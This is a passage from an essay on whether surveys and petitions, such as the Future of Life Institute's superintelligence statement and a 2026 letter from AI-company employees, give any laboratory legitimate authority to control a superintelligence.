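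All these questions concern development or regulation, not who should give orders to a finished system. A person could easily trust the European Union to write safety rules without wanting it to command a superintelligence. The polls also predate the handover debate of November 2026, and opinions about something so unfamiliar could change quickly. In Parekh's reading, AI is popular across Asia, Africa and Latin America and least liked in the United States and Europe, so an American poll would be a poor guide to what the world wants.

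### Petitions

The best-known petition on superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Because the signatories chose to sign, they are not a representative sample of the public.

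The range of signatories shows that the worry crosses political lines. The number of signatures doesn't measure how common the worry is, because people who disagreed had no way to register it.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Constantin counts among the calls that OpenAI's proposal builds on. The signers know the technology and risked annoying their employers, so the letter is better evidence of concern inside the industry than a similar number of signatures from the general public would be. It doesn't show what their colleagues think, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, or may have agreed but stayed quiet to protect their jobs.

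It isn't clear whether anyone from SSI signed either document. The company's whole staff would have made up only about 4 per cent of the names on the July letter, but even a few signatures would have been informative, because SSI's employees say almost nothing in public about who should control what they are building.

### Why popularity isn't permission

Surveys and petitions can show that people accept a laboratory's power, which is legitimacy only in the descriptive sense. A popular laboratory could still fail most of political philosophy's tests of legitimacy. Its supporters might be misinformed, they might change their minds too late, and they can't consent for those who said no.

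Surveys can still disprove a company's claim that the public has agreed to its plan. The *Statement on Superintelligence* uses public opinion in roughly this way, since it makes public support necessary but not sufficient.

If 80 per cent of people in every country told a pollster that they trusted Sutskever with a superintelligence, he would have more acceptance than any living politician. But if he then used it to disable his rivals, those people would have no way to overrule or replace him, and further polls could only record what they thought of his actions.
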